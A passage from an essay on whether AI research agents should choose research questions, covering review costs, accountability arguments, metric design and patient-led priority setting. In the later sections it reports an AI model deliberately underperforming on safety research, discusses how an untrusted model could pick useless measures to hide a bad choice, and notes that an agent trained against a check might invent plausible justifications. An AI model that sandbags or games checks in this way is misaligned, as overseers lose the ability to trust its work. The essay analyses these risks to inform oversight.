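| Approve a shortlist | 3 to 6 minutes per question and reviewer | Pointless, unethical or impractical questions | Better questions the agent left out |
| Choose among finished studies | Hours per paper and reviewer | Errors and failed methods | Time and money already wasted |
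| Audit a random sample | The same per item, but for fewer items | Faults that many studies share | Rare faults and most individual bad studies |

Setting the research area takes the least time and can have a large effect. Fujimura found that adding one sentence coincided with a shift in topic from computer caches to drinking water. But a person who asks for research on water safety doesn't control whether the agent picks a good question.

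Approving a shortlist also takes little time. Zhang and colleagues' survey took 20 to 30 minutes for seven ideas, and the researchers in TASTE had six minutes per proposal. At those speeds, four experts would need a total of about one and a half to three hours to each read a list of seven questions. They could reject a trial of lead test strips because the council has already decided to hand them out. But they couldn't reliably tell which of two good questions is better, and they would miss many problems that appear only once somebody does the work, as the Stanford follow-up showed.

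The student project that Ai2 describes combined both kinds of control. Instructors chose ten of 25 proposed datasets and questions and narrowed some of them, and students then checked what AutoDiscovery produced. The team with the simulated reactor data found none of the resulting hypotheses worth pursuing. Checking them took some of the students' time, but it used far fewer resources than testing a bad hypothesis in a laboratory.

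Choosing among finished studies gives people the most information but takes the most work. If a careful review takes three hours, having three experts read each of ten papers takes 90 hours. Choosing this way can also mislead readers. Suppose an agent runs ten independent studies of a treatment that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them finds an effect, and a person would probably find that study the most exciting. Publishing all ten avoids this problem.

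An audit works best for faults that keep coming back. If a share $p$ of an agent's studies has a certain fault, a random sample of $n$ includes at least one example with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A sample of 20 studies has an 88% chance of including a fault that affects one study in ten, but only an 18% chance of including one that affects one in a hundred. The audit should also cover questions the agent rejected, since no other check in the table shows whether any of them were better than the ones it chose. In a day, one expert could read all 72 candidates that Fujimura's agent rejected, at three to six minutes each.

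Researchers disagree about whether AI will make it easier to judge which questions matter. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that automation makes papers easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to decide whether a question matters. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) also expects the choice of questions to become a bottleneck, but points out that capable agents should make choosing easier too, because it involves reasoning. Both can be partly right. An agent can save the reviewer hours by collecting the earlier studies and working out what each possible answer would imply, but someone still has to ask the council whether it would act on the answer.

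### Whether people can delegate judgements of importance

Some people think that AI shouldn't choose research questions however good its judgement becomes. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Science has no value apart from what people value. A tree doesn't care about climate research.
2. There are far more possible questions than time, attention and money to answer them, so science is largely a matter of allocating resources.
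3. What makes a question important depends on personal goals, ethics and shared priorities.
4. An AI can't be accountable for a choice that depends on such values, even if it chooses well.
5. People must therefore select the questions and evaluate the answers.

Importance plausibly depends on human values, but it doesn't follow that a human has to judge it. The best treatment for a patient depends on what the patient values, and a doctor who listens carefully can often recommend it. Similarly, lead in the water matters because people care about their children's health. An agent that knows this might work out which study would best protect the children, even if it has no values of its own.

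The argument therefore has to rest mostly on accountability. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, in their contribution to *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), also want key decisions to stay with human scientists for this reason. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI can't lose its job, go to prison or compensate anyone it harms. But accountability only requires somebody to answer for a choice, and people can do that for choices they delegate. The head of a funding agency answers for grants that the staff picked, and could answer for an agent's picks in the same way.

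*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. If one person has to approve 500 questions in an afternoon, they have about half a minute for each, and it would be unfair to blame them for approving a bad one. The responsible person needs the power to stop a study and enough time to check the agent's reasons.

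Tan also argues that choosing questions helps scientists understand their subject, and compares handing over the choice to taking a forklift to the gym. This is a good reason for scientists to keep choosing some questions, especially in fields where understanding is the goal. It matters less to a council that wants to know whether its water filters work. Tan has a stake in the issue, having built a platform on which scientists rate and select research ideas, but this limited argument seems right.

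Krenn and Champion instead want to turn aims such as curiosity, surprise and understanding into objectives that a computer can calculate without reference to human psychology. Curiosity is the most developed example. Researchers have rewarded programs for seeking out situations whose outcomes the programs can't predict, and these programs learned to play many computer games without using the score.

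But an agent with only this reward might count the dental practices at odd-numbered addresses in Lyon, since it can't predict the total. Krenn and Champion's best example of computable creativity, IBM's recipe program Chef Watson, avoided such results by combining novelty with usefulness. It measured usefulness as predicted tastiness, which it estimated partly from people's ratings of flavours, so human preferences helped keep it from proposing novel but disgusting meals. Krenn and Champion also admit that even with the SciMuse ratings, they can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

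Their proposal is therefore a better answer to Tan for theoretical significance than for policy relevance. What people want has little bearing on how much an answer would change a field's beliefs, but it does affect how much a city should spend to protect a child from lead. Krenn and Champion don't really dispute this, since they too would leave such decisions to people.

A simpler reply to Tan is that people can tell an agent what they value. The council could instruct it to prefer questions whose answers would protect young children, and the agent could apply this to a thousand candidates. Priorities were steady in Zhang and colleagues' study, which gives this reply some support. But short instructions leave conflicts unresolved. One study might slightly reduce lead exposure for 10,000 households, while another might greatly reduce it for 50. The instruction to protect young children doesn't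 determine which is more important, so the agent will have to guess unless it asks. Asking solves the problem, as long as the agent notices that the instructions don't settle the matter.

### Who chooses the measures

People often turn instructions into scores, because a score is easy to apply to a thousand questions. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, treats automated evaluation of science as a problem of reward design. Researchers will put more effort into whatever an AI reviewer measures, and less into things that are harder to measure. Hullman is comfortable with AI that looks for fake citations or results that don't follow from the data, but objects to reviewing systems that use signs of rigour, such as whether researchers registered their plans in advance, to decide which research is valuable.

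Hullman wants developers to state, separately for each use of a signal, what it is supposed to reveal, which decision it should affect, when it fails, how reviewers might misread it and how authors will adapt. In one of Hullman's calculations, knowing whether a result replicated helped identify studies with a strong signal but didn't help determine whether an effect was positive or negative. Hullman doesn't want to ban AI review or wait for a reviewer that nobody can game, because no such reviewer is possible.

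Fujimura's check for policy relevance shows why this is useful. It fails if the agent names a decision that nobody is making. A reviewer might assume the agent had confirmed the decision with an official. If developers trained an agent to pass the check, it would probably learn to invent a plausible decision for every question, including the one about the dentists.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve these problems. Hullman cites studies in which people relied too heavily on what an AI showed them, especially when they lacked the time or knowledge to check it. If the developers can't say what a warning means, the reviewer probably won't know either.

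A similar argument comes from AI safety research, where people have an extra reason for caution because the AI doing the research may itself be untrustworthy. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research. It proposes giving AI the tasks where success is measured by a number anyone can check, such as making a model more resistant to attempts to get around its safety rules. Even an AI with bad intentions can't easily fake a good result on such a task. Human researchers would still decide which numbers are worth improving and why.

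An untrusted model could choose to improve something harmless but useless, and its excellent score would hide the bad choice. This is a strong argument against letting such a model pick its own measures. But the argument depends on distrust, so it would lose much of its force if researchers found a way to verify a model's reasons for choosing.

### Who should say which policy questions matter

If people should set the agenda, it still has to be settled which people. Asking mathematicians may be enough in pure mathematics, but research for public policy affects many people who aren't researchers, and they may want different things. In health research, researchers usually decide which questions to study and funders decide what to pay for. According to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, these choices can differ markedly from the views of patients, carers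 and the professionals who treat them. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied with those in registered trials, and found an important mismatch.

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, runs a process meant to correct this. For each health condition or area of care, a partnership collects unanswered questions from patients, carers and clinicians, and from existing guidelines and reviews. The organisers merge duplicates and remove questions research has already answered, which typically leaves 60 to 70. A wider group of patients, carers and clinicians then votes in a survey, and about 25 questions go to a workshop, where 12 to 30 people discuss and rank them until they agree on a top ten.

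*Ethics and health research priority setting* explains that the survey gives patients and carers the same weight as clinicians. The process excludes companies, and also researchers who aren't patients, carers or clinicians. These researchers know the most about the science, but if they had a vote, they could easily use it to favour their own speciality. They can still help to establish which questions nobody has answered, where their knowledge is most useful.

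The process gives officials no separate vote. For many policy questions they should have one, because they know which decisions are still open, but they shouldn't choose the questions alone. A council that put off replacing its lead pipes for ten years has little reason to ask how many children the delay harmed. Residents have good reason to ask, but they may not know about the lead because they can't see or taste it. Someone with technical knowledge has to raise the question first, and an AI agent could do that well.

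An agent could also do much of the work of merging duplicates and checking the evidence. The organisers would have to watch this step closely, because automated checks sometimes mistake new ideas for old ones and reject them, and a patient's question could be dropped before anyone voted on it. People should still do the voting, since its purpose is to find out what they want.

A different group of 20 people might well choose a different top ten, just as a second NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers the first had accepted. Organisers could measure how much the lists differ by giving the same 25 questions to two workshops. The lists are meant to highlight important areas, so an agent that starts from one still has to find a specific question that a study can answer. The patients who voted won't have seen that question, but showing some of them a shortlist before the study begins would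 take only a few minutes.
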